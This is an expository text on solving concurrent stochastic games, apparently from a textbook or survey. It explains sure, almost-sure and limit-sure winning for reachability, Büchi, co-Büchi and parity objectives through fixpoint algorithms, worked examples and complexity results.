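The outer set $W$ contains the states that might still be winning, and it starts with every state. While $W$ stays fixed, $X$ grows outwards from the target by adding states from which player 1 can make progress without too much risk of leaving $W$. When $X$ stops growing, it becomes the new $W$, and $X$ starts again from the empty set. The computation ends when a pass leaves $W$ unchanged.

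Let $P_s^{x,y}(X)$ be the probability that the next state is in $X$ if the players choose their actions at $s$ from the distributions $x$ and $y$. The operator $\mathrm{pre}(W,X)$ contains $s$ under these conditions:

- Sure: $\exists x\ \forall y:\ P_s^{x,y}(X)=1$.
- Almost-sure: $\exists x\ \forall y:\ P_s^{x,y}(W)=1$ and $P_s^{x,y}(X)>0$.
- Limit-sure: $\forall\alpha>0\ \exists x\ \forall y:\ P_s^{x,y}(X)>\alpha\,P_s^{x,y}(S\setminus W)$.

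To win surely, player 1 has to enter $X$ whatever happens. $W$ then has no effect, so the operator is $\mathrm{Pre}(X)$ and the formula simplifies to $\mu X.(\mathrm{Pre}(X)\cup T)$. This is the standard algorithm for turn-based games, because sure winning can be decided on the sequential version of a game.

To win almost surely, player 1 only needs some chance of progress in each round, because there will be more rounds. But player 1 can never risk leaving $W$, since from any state outside $W$ player 2 can, with positive probability, make the target unreachable.

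To win limit-surely, player 1 may risk leaving $W$, provided that the ratio of the chance of progress to the chance of leaving $W$ can be made arbitrarily large. The distribution $x$ may depend on the ratio required.

### The three computations on Skirmish

The target, *home*, belongs to $X$ from the first step in every mode. A play that reaches *wet* never leaves it, so only *hide* remains to be decided.

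Player 1 surely wins from *hide* only if some action there leads to *home* whatever player 2 does. Hiding does not, because player 2 may wait, and running does not, because player 2 may throw. The sure-winning set is therefore {*home*}.

The almost-sure computation begins with all three states in $W$. Player 1 cannot leave this set, so any chance of reaching *home* is enough to keep a state in the first pass. If player 1 plays both actions with positive probability at *hide*, the game may reach *home* whether player 2 waits or throws. The first pass therefore keeps *hide* and removes only *wet*.

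In the second pass, $W$ is {*hide*, *home*}. Running could now lead out of $W$, so player 1 may only hide. If player 2 waits, the play stays at *hide* and has no chance of reaching *home*. We therefore remove *hide*, which survived the first pass only because player 1 was still allowed to run. A third pass changes nothing.

The first pass of the limit-sure computation is the same, since nothing lies outside $W$ yet. In the second pass, let player 1 run with probability $\varepsilon$ and player 2 throw with probability $q>0$. The chance of going to *home*, divided by the chance of going to *wet*, is

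$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-q)+(1-\varepsilon)q}{\varepsilon q}=\frac{1-q}{q}+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If player 2 does not throw, player 1 gets home with probability $\varepsilon$ and takes no risk. A small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the odds as good as desired, so *hide* stays.

| Mode | $W$ after pass 1 | $W$ after pass 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
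| Sure | *home* | *home* | *home* |
| Almost-sure | *hide*, *home* | *home* | *home* |
| Limit-sure | *hide*, *home* | *hide*, *home* | *hide*, *home* |

If player 1 runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round, player 2 faces a Markov decision process and has a deterministic, memoryless best reply. Player 1 gets home with probability 1 if player 2 always waits, and with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if player 2 throws in the first round. This strategy therefore guarantees that player 1 gets home with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

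### Computing the operators without probabilities

The definitions of the almost-sure and limit-sure operators range over infinitely many distributions. De Alfaro and colleagues replace them with a procedure that marks actions. For a state $s$ and sets $X\subseteq W$, it repeats two steps until no new marks appear:

1. Mark each action of player 1 that can lead out of $W$ only against actions of player 2 that already have a mark. At the start, these are the actions that cannot lead out of $W$ at all.
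2. Mark each action of player 2 against which some marked action of player 1 may lead into $X$.

The limit-sure operator includes the state exactly when every action of player 2 ends up marked. For the almost-sure operator, we carry out each step only once and then make the same check.

At *hide*, with $W$ = {*hide*, *home*} and $X$ = {*home*}, we first mark hiding, then throwing, since a throw at a hiding player leads to *home*. The almost-sure check stops here and fails because waiting is unmarked. The limit-sure procedure continues and marks running, because running is dangerous only against a throw, which is already marked. It then marks waiting.

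The round in which an action of player 1 is marked, counting from 0, also determines how often player 1 should choose it. Each action marked in round $i>0$ gets probability $\varepsilon^i$, and those marked in round 0 share the remaining probability equally. In Skirmish, running therefore gets probability $\varepsilon$.

A game with three actions needs $\varepsilon^2$ as well as $\varepsilon$. Suppose each player picks 0, 1 or 2. Player 1 reaches the target if the numbers are equal, loses forever if player 1's number is higher, and plays another round if it is lower. Player 1's 0 is always safe, so it gets a mark in marking round 0, as does player 2's 0. Player 1's 1 loses only to player 2's 0, which already has a mark, so both players' 1s get marks in marking round 1. Both players' 2s follow in marking round 2. Player 1 therefore picks 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, 2 with probability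 $\varepsilon^2$, and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon=1/100$, player 1's odds of winning rather losing in a single round of play are about 98 to 1 if player 2 picks 0 and 100 to 1 if player 2 picks 1. If player 2 picks 2, player 1 cannot lose in that round.

The same reasoning works at any state where all of player 2's actions have marks. Suppose an action $b$ received its mark in round $i$. Then player 1 has an action that can lead into $X$ against $b$, and plays it with probability of order $\varepsilon^i$ or more. Every action that can lead out of $W$ against $b$ received its mark later, so player 1 plays it with probability at most $\varepsilon^{i+1}$. The odds of entering $X$ rather than leaving $W$ therefore grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Player 2 cannot improve these odds by mixing actions, because mixing only averages the probabilities.

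If some of player 2's actions are unmarked, player 2 can choose uniformly among them. Player 1's marked actions then never lead into $X$, because any action of player 2 that allowed this would be marked. Each of player 1's unmarked actions can lead out of $W$ against at least one of player 2's unmarked actions. Player 1 can therefore make progress only by using an action that leaves $W$ with probability at least $p/m$, so the odds never exceed $m/p$.

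The marks depend only on which transitions are possible, so player 1 would still win Skirmish limit-surely but not almost surely if the snowball missed 999 times in 1,000.

The marks also explain why almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based games. If player 2 has only one action at a state, that action is marked in round 0 or never, because none of player 1's remaining actions can be marked before it. If player 1 has only one action, no other action can be marked before that one. In both cases the procedure never needs a second round.

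### Why almost-sure winning takes no memory but spoiling it does

Let $W$ now be the final result of the almost-sure computation. Player 1 wins by choosing uniformly, at each state of $W$, among the actions that cannot leave $W$. Whatever player 2 does, the play moves with probability at least $p/m$ to a state that the inner computation added before the current one. From anywhere in $W$, player 1 therefore reaches the target within $n$ rounds with probability at least $r=(p/m)^n$. The chance of missing the target throughout $k$ blocks of $n$ rounds is at most $(1-r)^k$, which tends to 0, so player 1 wins with probability 1. The expected number of rounds is at most $n/r$.

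It remains to show that the algorithm removes only states from which player 1 cannot win almost surely. Suppose a pass shrinks $W$ to $W'$, and call the set of removed states the trap. At each state in the trap, player 2 has a holding action that keeps the play in the trap as long as player 1 uses only actions that cannot leave $W$. If player 1 uses an action that can leave $W$, player 2 does better to choose uniformly among all actions, which gives a positive chance of leaving $W$ for a state that an earlier pass removed.

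Player 2 has to prepare for both cases without knowing whether player 1 will ever take a risk. In the 2007 version by de Alfaro and colleagues, player 2 uses the holding action in round $j$ with probability $q_j=2^{-1/2^j}$, for $j=1,2,3,\dots$, and otherwise chooses uniformly. The product of all the $q_j$ is 1/2, so if player 1 never takes a risk, the play stays in the trap forever with probability at least 1/2. If player 1 ever does, the play has a positive chance of leaving $W$, and player 2 continues in the same way from a state removed earlier. The first pass causes no difficulty because $W$ is then the set of all states, so player 1 cannot leave it and can only remain in the trap.

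In Skirmish, the trap in the second pass is {*hide*} and the holding action is waiting. As in the earlier strategy that showed player 2 wins Skirmish positively, player 2 throws less and less often. The 1998 paper derives this kind of strategy from a coin that player 2 tosses secretly before the game. Player 2 never throws if it shows heads and throws with probability 1/2 in each round if it shows tails. Player 2 can imitate the secret coin by throwing in round $k$ with probability $1/(2^k+2)$. This probability falls because the longer player 2 has waited, the more likely it is that the coin showed heads.

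Player 2 cannot spoil the win with finite memory. Suppose player 1 knows player 2's finite-memory strategy. Player 1 can then avoid getting wet by hiding whenever there is any chance of a throw and running otherwise. If player 2 is certain to wait in some round, player 1 runs home in that round. Otherwise, every round has a chance of a throw. Because player 2's memory has only finitely many possible contents, that chance is always at least some fixed positive number, so player 2 eventually throws with probability 1, and player 1, who is hiding, gets home. To spoil the win, player 2 must keep the probability of throwing positive but shrink it so fast that the throw may never happen, which requires counting the rounds.

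Although the value for player 2 is 0, this strategy achieves more than 0 against every strategy of player 1. *Beyond Optimality* (2026) calls such a strategy hyperoptimal and cites Hide-or-Run, a game nearly identical to Skirmish, as the standard example.

### Why limit-sure winning and spoiling take no memory

In a game with several states like *hide*, player 1 must also keep the separate risks from adding up. Suppose the inner computation adds the states one at a time, and $s$ comes next after the set $X$. From $s$, the play may enter $X$, leave $W$, or move to a state that the computation adds later. Let $\gamma$ be the chance of entering $X$ in one round, let the chance of leaving $W$ be at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, and suppose that player 1 can get back from the later states to $s$ or $X$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the probability $r$ of eventually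 entering $X$ satisfies

$$r\ \ge\ \gamma+(1-\gamma-\gamma\varepsilon)(1-\eta)\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon+\eta}.$$

If $\eta\le\gamma\varepsilon$, then $r$ is at least $1/(1+2\varepsilon)$, which tends to 1 as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. Since $\gamma$ may be a power of $\varepsilon$, player 1 has to be far more cautious in states further from the target, and the probabilities can become extremely small in larger games. Each of these strategies is memoryless because it needs only one distribution per state.

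Player 2's spoiling strategy is also memoryless. In a trap, player 2 chooses uniformly among the unmarked actions. At each step, the probability that the play leaves $W$ for a state removed earlier is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability that it escapes to $W'$. By induction, player 1's probability of reaching the target from such an earlier state is at most some number below 1, which gives a bound below 1 for the trap too. Waiting doesn't help player 1, because staying in the trap forever also means losing.

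### Running times and strategies

Marks never disappear while $X$ grows, so an efficient implementation can process each state, action and transition once per pass. Each pass then takes linear time, and every pass except the last removes at least one state. The total running time is therefore quadratic, as de Alfaro and colleagues prove for the almost-sure and limit-sure modes.

| Player 1's goal | Running time | Player 1's winning strategy | Player 2's spoiling strategy |
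|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, all three modes | linear | deterministic, memoryless | randomised, memoryless |
| Reachability, sure | linear | deterministic, memoryless | randomised, memoryless |
| Reachability, almost-sure | quadratic | randomised, memoryless | randomised, counts rounds |
| Reachability, limit-sure | quadratic | randomised, memoryless, one for each $\varepsilon$ | randomised, memoryless |

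These are the simplest kinds of strategy that suffice in every game, though simpler ones may suffice in particular games. In a game without chance, a deterministic memoryless strategy wins almost surely only if it also wins surely. Once player 1 fixes such a strategy, player 2 is choosing a path through a finite graph. If some infinite path avoids the target, player 2 can follow it, and the strategy does not win almost surely. Otherwise every path reaches the target, and the strategy wins surely.

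The modes also differ in how long player 1 may have to wait. A player who can win surely can reach the target within $n$ rounds. If player 1 can win almost surely but not surely, there is no such limit, though player 1 can keep the expected number of rounds finite. At a state that is only limit-sure winning, player 2 can make the expected number infinite whatever player 1 does, because the play may never reach the target. Even when player 1 gets home in Skirmish, running with probability 1/1,000 each round takes 1,000 rounds on average against an opponent who always waits.

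Polynomial-time algorithms also exist for deciding almost-sure and limit-sure reachability in branching concurrent games, as Etessami, Martinov and colleagues (2019) show in *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games*. In these games, a population of objects evolves, and the players' simultaneous choices for each object determine the probabilities of its possible offspring.

### A logic built on the algorithms

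The 1998 paper uses the algorithms to check specifications of systems with many components. Its logic, Randomized ATL, can express that a group of components can ensure a property surely, almost surely or limit-surely, whatever the other components do. The check treats the group as player 1 and all other components as player 2. For a property that combines safety with reachability, such as "the valve stays shut until the pressure has dropped", the computation begins with only the states in which the valve is shut or the pressure has already dropped. Checking a formula takes time quadratic in the size of the system and linear in the length of the formula.

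The efficiency depends on asking only about the three modes. Probabilistic ATL allows numerical bounds, such as "with probability at least 0.9". According to *Beyond Optimality*, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can check all formulas of this logic on concurrent games.

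## How are games about what happens infinitely often solved?

A player with a Büchi objective has to reach a set of states infinitely often, so the algorithm is the reachability computation with an added condition that each visit leaves another possible. Co-Büchi objectives are harder because player 1 can still win after any finite number of setbacks, and the algorithm has to distinguish a setback from a loss. Parity objectives combine both requirements, and their solution nests the co-Büchi solution inside itself. Only almost-sure and limit-sure winning need these methods, since the sequential version of a game determines the sure-winning states.

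### Büchi: each visit must leave the next one possible

Let $B$ be the set that player 1 wants to visit infinitely often. De Alfaro and Henzinger compute the winning states with the formula

$$\nu W.\,\mu X.\,\big((B\cap\mathrm{Pre}(W))\ \cup\ (\mathrm{pre}(W,X)\setminus B)\big).$$

Both operators are the same as in safety and reachability games, and only $\mathrm{pre}(W,X)$ differs between the two modes. In words, $W$ is the largest set of states from which player 1 can keep making progress towards a state in $B$ where some action is certain to keep the play in $W$.

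The reachability formula had a fixed target $T$. Here the target is $B\cap\mathrm{Pre}(W)$, because a visit to $B$ doesn't help if the play then has to leave $W$. This target shrinks along with $W$.

Allowing a small risk at the states in $B$ as well would not help player 1, because, as in safety games, if player 1 can make the risk of leaving $W$ arbitrarily small, player 1 can also avoid it altogether.

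In Skirmish, let $B$ contain only *home*, from which the play returns to *hide*:

| Mode | $W$ after pass 1 | $W$ after pass 2 | $W$ after pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure | *hide*, *home* | *home* | empty |
| Limit-sure | *hide*, *home* | *hide*, *home* | *hide*, *home* |

The first two passes are the same as for reaching *home* once. In the almost-sure computation, the third pass removes *home* because it leads to *hide*, which is no longer in $W$. In the limit-sure computation, *hide* stays in $W$, so *home* does too.

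Player 1 can win almost surely with the same kind of memoryless strategy as in reachability games. Since the play never leaves $W$, each visit to $B$ is followed by another with probability 1.

To win limit-surely, player 1 has to spread a limited amount of risk over infinitely many trips. To keep the total risk to at most 1/100, player 1 can run with probability 1/200 in each round until the first visit to *home*, then with probability 1/400 until the second, and so on, halving the probability after each visit. If the probability stayed at 1/200, an opponent who always throws would eventually hit player 1 with probability 1. The trips get longer as the probability falls. Against an opponent who always waits, the first three take 200, 400 and 800 rounds on average.

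From a state outside the limit-sure set, player 2 can prevent a limit-sure win with a memoryless strategy like the one for reachability games. Here, though, player 2 only has to keep the play out of $B$ after some point.

The algorithm takes quadratic time in both modes. Reachability is a special case of Büchi, so a faster Büchi algorithm would also solve reachability games faster. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) gives a quadratic algorithm for almost-sure questions about long-run averages and notes that this running time matches the best bound then known for almost-sure reachability.

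### Co-Büchi: success, failure and nuisance

Let $C$ be the set where player 1 wants the play to settle. De Alfaro and Henzinger distinguish three kinds of transition that matter to player 1. A success brings the play closer to settling in $C$. A failure takes the play to a state from which player 1 can no longer win in the required mode. A nuisance takes the play out of $C$ for a while, and hurts player 1 only if it happens infinitely often. Any other transition is neutral.

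They illustrate this with two games, and the following pair works in the same way. The players have a choice only at the state *choice*. From *detour* the play returns to *choice*, and it never leaves *done* or *lost*. The set $C$ contains *choice* and *done*. The games differ in a single entry:

| At *choice* | Player 2 picks $c$ | Player 2 picks $d$ | Player 2 picks $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks $a$ | *detour* | *done* | stay |
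| Player 1 picks $b$ | *done* | *detour* in game 1, *lost* in game 2 | stay |

In game 1, player 1 wins with probability 1 by picking $a$ and $b$ with probability 1/2 each. Whenever player 2 picks $c$ or $d$, the play goes to *done* or *detour* with equal probability. The chance of $k$ detours is at most $2^{-k}$, so the chance of infinitely many is 0. If player 2 picks $e$ forever, the play stays at *choice* and never reaches *done*, but player 1 still wins.

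In game 2, picking $b$ risks a failure. If player 1 avoids this risk by always picking $a$, player 2 can always pick $c$ and cause a detour every time. Player 1 cannot win with probability 1 because, as in Skirmish, player 2 can reduce the probability of picking $d$ so fast that $d$ may never be picked.

But player 1 can come as close as desired by picking $b$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $a$ otherwise. Against $d$, success is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as likely as failure. Against $c$, the play reaches success with probability $\varepsilon$ and takes a detour with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The chance of success is small, but it stays the same in every round, so the detours eventually stop. With $\varepsilon=1/100$, player 1 loses with probability at most 1/100 and may go through 99 detours on average. If the way back from *detour* were also risky, player 1 would have to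 make that risk small compared with $\varepsilon$, because the play might return so many times.

### An operator with three arguments

The operator $\mathrm{pre}(W,X)$ can describe success as entering $X$ and failure as leaving $W$, but it has no way to describe a nuisance. We therefore need a third set $Y$, with $X\subseteq Y\subseteq W$, in which player 1 is currently trying to stay. Leaving $Y$ without leaving $W$ is a nuisance. The new operator $\mathrm{pre}(W,Y,X)$ contains a state $s$ under these conditions, where $b$ ranges over player 2's actions:

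- Almost-sure: $\exists x\ \forall b:\ P_s^{x,b}(W)=1$, and either $P_s^{x,b}(Y)=1$ or $P_s^{x,b}(X)>0$.
- Limit-sure: $\forall\alpha>0\ \exists x\ \forall b:$ either $P_s^{x,b}(Y)=1$ or $P_s^{x,b}(X)>\alpha\,P_s^{x,b}(S\setminus W)$.

So against each action of player 2, player 1 must either be certain to stay in $Y$ or have a chance of success at acceptable risk. De Alfaro and Henzinger instead require the chance of success to be at least some fixed fraction $\beta$ of the chance of leaving $Y$. The two conditions are equivalent because player 2 has only finitely many actions, so $\beta$ can be the smallest of finitely many positive ratios. The fraction may be tiny, but it must be positive, since otherwise play could leave $Y$ infinitely often without a success.

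Chatterjee and colleagues emphasise that player 1 has to use the same distribution $x$ for both alternatives. An example is *choice* in game 1, with $X$ = {*done*} and $Y$ = {*choice*, *done*}. Player 1 cannot be certain to stay in $Y$, because either action may lead to *detour*, and cannot always have a chance of success, because player 2 may pick $e$. But tossing a coin satisfies the new condition, because it gives a chance of success against $c$ and $d$ and is certain to stay in $Y$ against $e$.

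The formula for co-Büchi games is

$$\nu W.\,\mu X.\,\nu Y.\,\big((C\cap\mathrm{pre}(W,Y,X))\ \cup\ (\mathrm{pre}(W,X)\setminus C)\big).$$

While $W$ stays fixed, $X$ grows in layers. $X$ starts empty, so success is impossible and $Y$ shrinks to the states from which player 1 can stay in $C$ forever with certainty, which form the first layer. After that, a state outside $C$ can join $X$ only if player 1 can make progress from it, as in a reachability game. States in $C$ can join as a block if player 1 can remain in the block or move to an earlier layer.

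In both games, the first layer is {*done*}, then *choice* joins, and then *detour*, which leads to *choice*. In game 2, the first pass removes *lost*, so picking $b$ may take the play out of $W$. In the almost-sure computation, this leaves player 1 with only $a$, which has no chance of success against $c$, and the result shrinks to {*done*}. In the limit-sure computation, player 1 can still pick $b$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and all three states remain.

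We can compute the limit-sure operator with the marks from reachability games. There, a state passed only if every action of player 2 received a mark. Here, some of them may remain unmarked if player 1's marked actions are certain to keep the play in $Y$ against them. If one of player 1's marked actions fails this test, we remove it and repeat the marking. The state passes if player 1 has an action left at the end. At *choice* in game 2, $a$, $d$, $b$ and $c$ receive marks in that order and $e$ receives none. Neither $a$ nor $b$ leaves $Y$ against $e$, so the state passes.

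### Parity: one co-Büchi game inside another

A co-Büchi game is a parity game with priorities 0 and 1, where $C$ contains the states with priority 0. To handle priorities 2 and 3 as well, we use the co-Büchi solution twice. In the outer co-Büchi game, player 1 must see priority 3 only finitely often. In the inner game, played between visits to priority 3, player 1 must keep returning to priority 2 or eventually see only priority 0.

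The outer game uses the sets $W$, $X$ and $Y$ as before. The inner game uses $Y$ as its own outermost set and adds $X'$ and $Y'$, so the formula begins with $\nu W.\,\mu X.\,\nu Y.\,\mu X'.\,\nu Y'$. The operator at each state depends on the state's priority. In the limit-sure mode, player 1 needs, for every $\alpha>0$, a distribution $x$ such that at least one of the listed conditions holds whatever distribution $y$ player 2 chooses:

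| Priority of $s$ | Player 1 must achieve at least one of these |
|---|---|
| 3 | $P_s^{x,y}(X)>\alpha P_s^{x,y}(S\setminus W)$ |
| 2 | the condition for priority 3, or $P_s^{x,y}(Y)=1$ |
| 1 | the condition for priority 3, or $P_s^{x,y}(X')>\alpha P_s^{x,y}(S\setminus Y)$ |
| 0 | either condition for priority 1, or $P_s^{x,y}(Y')=1$ |

Player 1 must avoid visiting priority 3 infinitely often, so from a state with priority 3 player 1 has to move into $X$. From priority 2, player 1 may stay in $Y$, because visiting priority 2 infinitely often is fine as long as priority 3 is not also visited infinitely often. Priority 1 is harmless if priority 2 eventually follows, so from priority 1 player 1 can also make progress within $Y$, through the layers of $X'$ that grow outwards from the states with priority 2. From priority 0, player 1 may also remain in $Y'$.

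For $2d$ priorities we repeat this step $d-1$ times. Each additional pair of priorities adds a greatest and a least fixpoint to the formula and another progress condition to the operator. The formula for priorities 0 to $2d-1$ therefore has $2d+1$ nested fixpoints. The marking procedure for the operator also has additional loops over actions, so the computation is nested over sets of actions as well as sets of states.

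For almost-sure winning, player 1 must be certain to stay in the outermost set $W$, and any positive chance of entering $X$ counts as progress. The inner conditions still allow small risks, because if play leaves $Y$ but stays in $W$, player 1 only has to play another round of the outer game.

De Alfaro and Henzinger give an example in which that makes a difference. They change Skirmish so that the play returns from *wet* to *hide*, and give *hide* priority 1, *home* priority 2 and *wet* priority 3. Player 1 now has to get home infinitely often and be hit only finitely often. The computation runs as follows:

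1. At the start, $W$ and $Y$ contain all three states and $X$ is empty. *Home* joins $X'$ because its successor is in $Y$, and *hide* joins because player 1 can make progress from there to *home*. *Wet* cannot join, since it has priority 3 and $X$ is empty.
2. $Y$ shrinks to {*hide*, *home*}. Running now risks leaving $Y$, but player 1 can make progress to *home* as much more likely than that as desired. Both states therefore stay, and together they become $X$.
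3. *Wet* leads to *hide*, which is now in $X$, so *wet* joins too. $W$ still contains every state, and the computation ends.

Player 1 never risks leaving $W$ here, so the result is the same in both modes and player 1 wins almost surely from every state. To do so, player 1 can run with probability $1/2^{k+1}$, where $k$ is the number of earlier visits to *home* and *wet*. The next such visit is then to *wet* with probability at most $1/2^{k+1}$. These bounds add up to 1, so player 1 is hit at most once on average, and the hits stop with probability 1. Memoryless strategies, which suffice for almost-sure winning in Büchi games, fail here.

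The same paper gives a general law behind this example. If player 2 cannot win a parity game limit-surely from any state, player 1 wins almost surely from every state. So a player who can win positively from some state can also win limit-surely from some state, though perhaps a different one. In the original Skirmish with a Büchi objective, for instance, player 2 wins only positively from *hide* but wins surely from *wet*.

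### Why divide and conquer fails

The standard recursive method for turn-based parity games starts with the states of the highest priority. It finds all states from which the player favored by that priority can force the game into one of them, sets these states aside, and solves the smaller game that remains. Depending on the result, it sets aside more states and repeats.

This works because the remaining states, from which player 1 cannot force a visit to the target, form a game of their own. If player 1 chooses the action at one of these states, every action leads to another of them. If player 2 chooses, at least one action does, and we can delete the others. The play then stays among these states whatever player 1 does.

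This argument fails when the players choose simultaneously. In Skirmish with *home* as the target, player 1 cannot be certain of reaching it from *hide* or *wet*. To turn these two states into a smaller game, we would have to delete every action of player 2 that may let the play escape to *home*. Waiting lets it escape if player 1 runs, and throwing lets it escape if player 1 hides, so player 2 would have no actions left. We cannot delete player 1's actions instead, because player 2 cannot forbid them.

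Switching to almost-sure winning does not help. Player 1 cannot reach *home* almost surely from *hide*, but player 2 must mix waiting and throwing to prevent it, so neither action can be deleted. What player 2 can prevent depends on the probabilities of the mixture, which a smaller game made by deleting actions cannot represent. Algorithms for concurrent games therefore use fixpoint formulas, which update sets of states without splitting the game or removing actions.

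### The gaps in the 2000 paper

Chatterjee and colleagues filled the gaps in the 2000 paper's treatment of limit-sure winning, first in their 2008 report and then in a 2011 journal article. The main change was to the operator for parity games, which had to be modified for the correctness proof (Chatterjee, 2011, *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games*).

The 2000 operator required player 1 to satisfy both an outer condition (favourable odds of entering $X$ rather than leaving $W$) and an inner condition. The 2008 operator requires only one of the conditions in the table above.

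This matters in the original Skirmish, where the play never leaves *wet* and the states have the same priorities 1, 2 and 3 as before. Player 1 wins limit-surely from *hide* and *home*, by running with ever smaller probabilities. The first pass removes *wet* from $W$, and the second starts with an empty $X$. Player 1 then has no chance of entering $X$ to offset a risk of leaving $W$, so the 2000 operator allows no such risk. Player 1 can therefore never run, and the computation wrongly ends with no winning states. Under the 2008 operator, good odds of reaching *home* rather than leaving $Y$ are enough, and the computation correctly returns *hide* and *home*.

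The repair also raised some of the running times for limit-sure winning, where $n$ is the size of the game:

| Objective | 2000 paper | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | $O(n^2)$ | $O(n^2)$ |
| co-Büchi | $O(n^3)$ | $O(n^4)$ |
| Parity with $2d$ priorities | $O(n^{2d+1})$ | $O(n^{2d+2})$ |

Almost-sure parity games are less well documented. The 2008 report omits them to save space, but states that algorithms for them can be derived from the limit-sure ones using techniques from the 2000 work. Chatterjee agrees that the almost-sure operators need a similar modification, and warns that some of the 2000 results about almost-sure winning require a careful proof.

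### A short certificate for an infinite strategy

The corrected algorithm takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities, but the exponent grows with that number, so the algorithm is not polynomial in general. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether player 1 wins limit-surely from a given state is in both NP and coNP. Deciding the winner of a turn-based parity game is also in both classes, and whether it can be done in polynomial time is an open question.

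A winning strategy cannot itself serve as the certificate for a "yes", because it may need infinite memory and probabilities that tend to 0. The certificate consists of two rankings instead:

- A ranking of the states records when each state joins the sets in the fixpoint computation. It shows where player 1 is making progress.
- A ranking of player 1's actions at each state records how rarely player 1 should choose them, as the order of the marks does in reachability games.

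In Skirmish with the Büchi objective, *home* comes before *hide* in the ranking of states, and hiding comes before running in the ranking of actions. The rankings don't include probabilities, but we can easily restore them by choosing a sequence $\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$ that shrinks fast enough and moving along it as the play proceeds. We can check the certificate in polynomial time, because we only need to compare the possible successors of each state with the rankings.

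A "no" answer has the same kind of certificate. Complementing the formula swaps least and greatest fixpoints and replaces each operator with its dual for player 2. The resulting rankings describe a spoiling strategy, so the problem is also in coNP.

Neither certificate uses the values of the transition probabilities, because the operators depend only on which transitions are possible. Changing a positive transition probability to another positive number therefore never changes the limit-sure states of a parity game, just as in reachability games.

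Chatterjee also asks which states player 1 can win from when its strategies are limited, for example to finite memory or to probabilities with bounded denominators. The winning sets can then be smaller, and computing them requires different formulas. His algorithms take $O(n^{2d+3})$ time, and deciding whether a state belongs to one of these sets is again in NP and coNP.

### Turning the game into a turn-based one

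The rankings also lead to a different algorithm. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008), in *Turn-Based Qualitative Solution of Concurrent Parity Games*, replace each state with a small turn-based game in which player 1 has to announce a ranking of actions and player 2 can challenge it. At a state with an odd priority, it proceeds as follows:

1. Player 1 names some of the available actions and claims that they deal with certain actions of player 2.
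2. Player 2 can challenge the claim by picking one of those actions. The next state then results from this action and a uniformly random choice among all the actions player 1 has named so far.
3. If player 2 does not challenge, player 1 names more actions and claims to deal with more of player 2's. Player 1 loses if no actions are left to name while some of player 2's are still outstanding.

At *hide* in Skirmish, player 1 first names hiding and claims to deal with a throw. If player 2 challenges, the play goes to *home*. Otherwise player 1 names running as well and claims to deal with waiting. If player 2 challenges this claim, the play goes to *home* or stays at *hide*, with probability 1/2 each. Player 2 can no longer challenge with a throw, so the play never reaches *wet* and player 1 wins with probability 1, even if the objective is to get home infinitely often. The turn-based game uses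 the order of the announcements in place of the small probability $\varepsilon$.

A state with an even priority has an additional opening stage, which covers the actions of player 2 against which player 1 can stay where the formula allows. The turn-based game has chance moves, but a known construction removes them and adds one priority. Player 1 wins the resulting game from exactly the states that are limit-sure winning in the concurrent game. Before this work, such a reduction was known only for almost-sure winning with Büchi and co-Büchi objectives.

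The reduction works because almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based parity games with a single objective. The two can differ when the player has two objectives. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) gives a Markov decision process in which the player must satisfy one parity objective surely and a second one with high probability. The player can bring the second probability arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot reach 1.

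Each state with $k$ actions in total becomes a turn-based game with $2^{O(k)}$ states, because the players can name any subset of actions. This makes the method a poor choice when a state has many actions. If the number of actions per state is bounded, the whole game grows only by a constant factor, and Chatterjee and colleagues get a better running time than the fixpoint algorithm's. With six priorities, for example, the exponent in the running time falls from 8 to 5.

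Every improvement in algorithms for turn-based parity games carries over in the same way. These games have had quasi-polynomial algorithms, whose exponent grows only logarithmically, since 2017. Deciding limit-sure winning in concurrent parity games with a bounded number of actions per state therefore takes quasi-polynomial time too.

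## What is the value of a game, and can a player achieve it exactly?

The algorithms for limit-sure winning decide whether a value is 1, and the answer depends only on which transitions are possible. A value strictly between 0 and 1 also depends on how likely those transitions are. To find it, we treat a single round as a matrix game whose payoffs are the values of the next state.

### The local equation

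Let $v(t)$ be the value of each state $t$. If the players choose $a$ and $b$ at $s$, the expected value of the next state is

$$M_s(a,b)=\sum_t \delta(s,a,b)(t)\,v(t).$$

These numbers form a matrix game $M_s$, and the value of that matrix game is the value of $s$:

$$v(s)=\mathrm{val}(M_s).$$

*Beyond Optimality* proves this by having player 1 use an optimal distribution for $M_s$ in the first round, and then a strategy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value from whichever state comes next. This guarantees at least $\mathrm{val}(M_s)-\varepsilon$. Player 2 can do the same and concede at most $\mathrm{val}(M_s)+\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the equation holds.

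In a reachability game, we also set $v=1$ on the target and assume that the play stays there once it arrives. The equations can still have several solutions. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) gives an example that we can shrink to one undecided state. Player 2 has no choice there. Player 1 can wait, which changes nothing, or toss a coin, which leads to the target or to a permanent loss with probability 1/2 each. The local equation is $v=\max(v,\frac12)$, and every number from 1/2 to 1 solves it. The true value is 1/2, because a player who waits forever never reaches the target. With $v=0.9$, waiting looks better than tossing only because we assumed that the state was worth 0.9.

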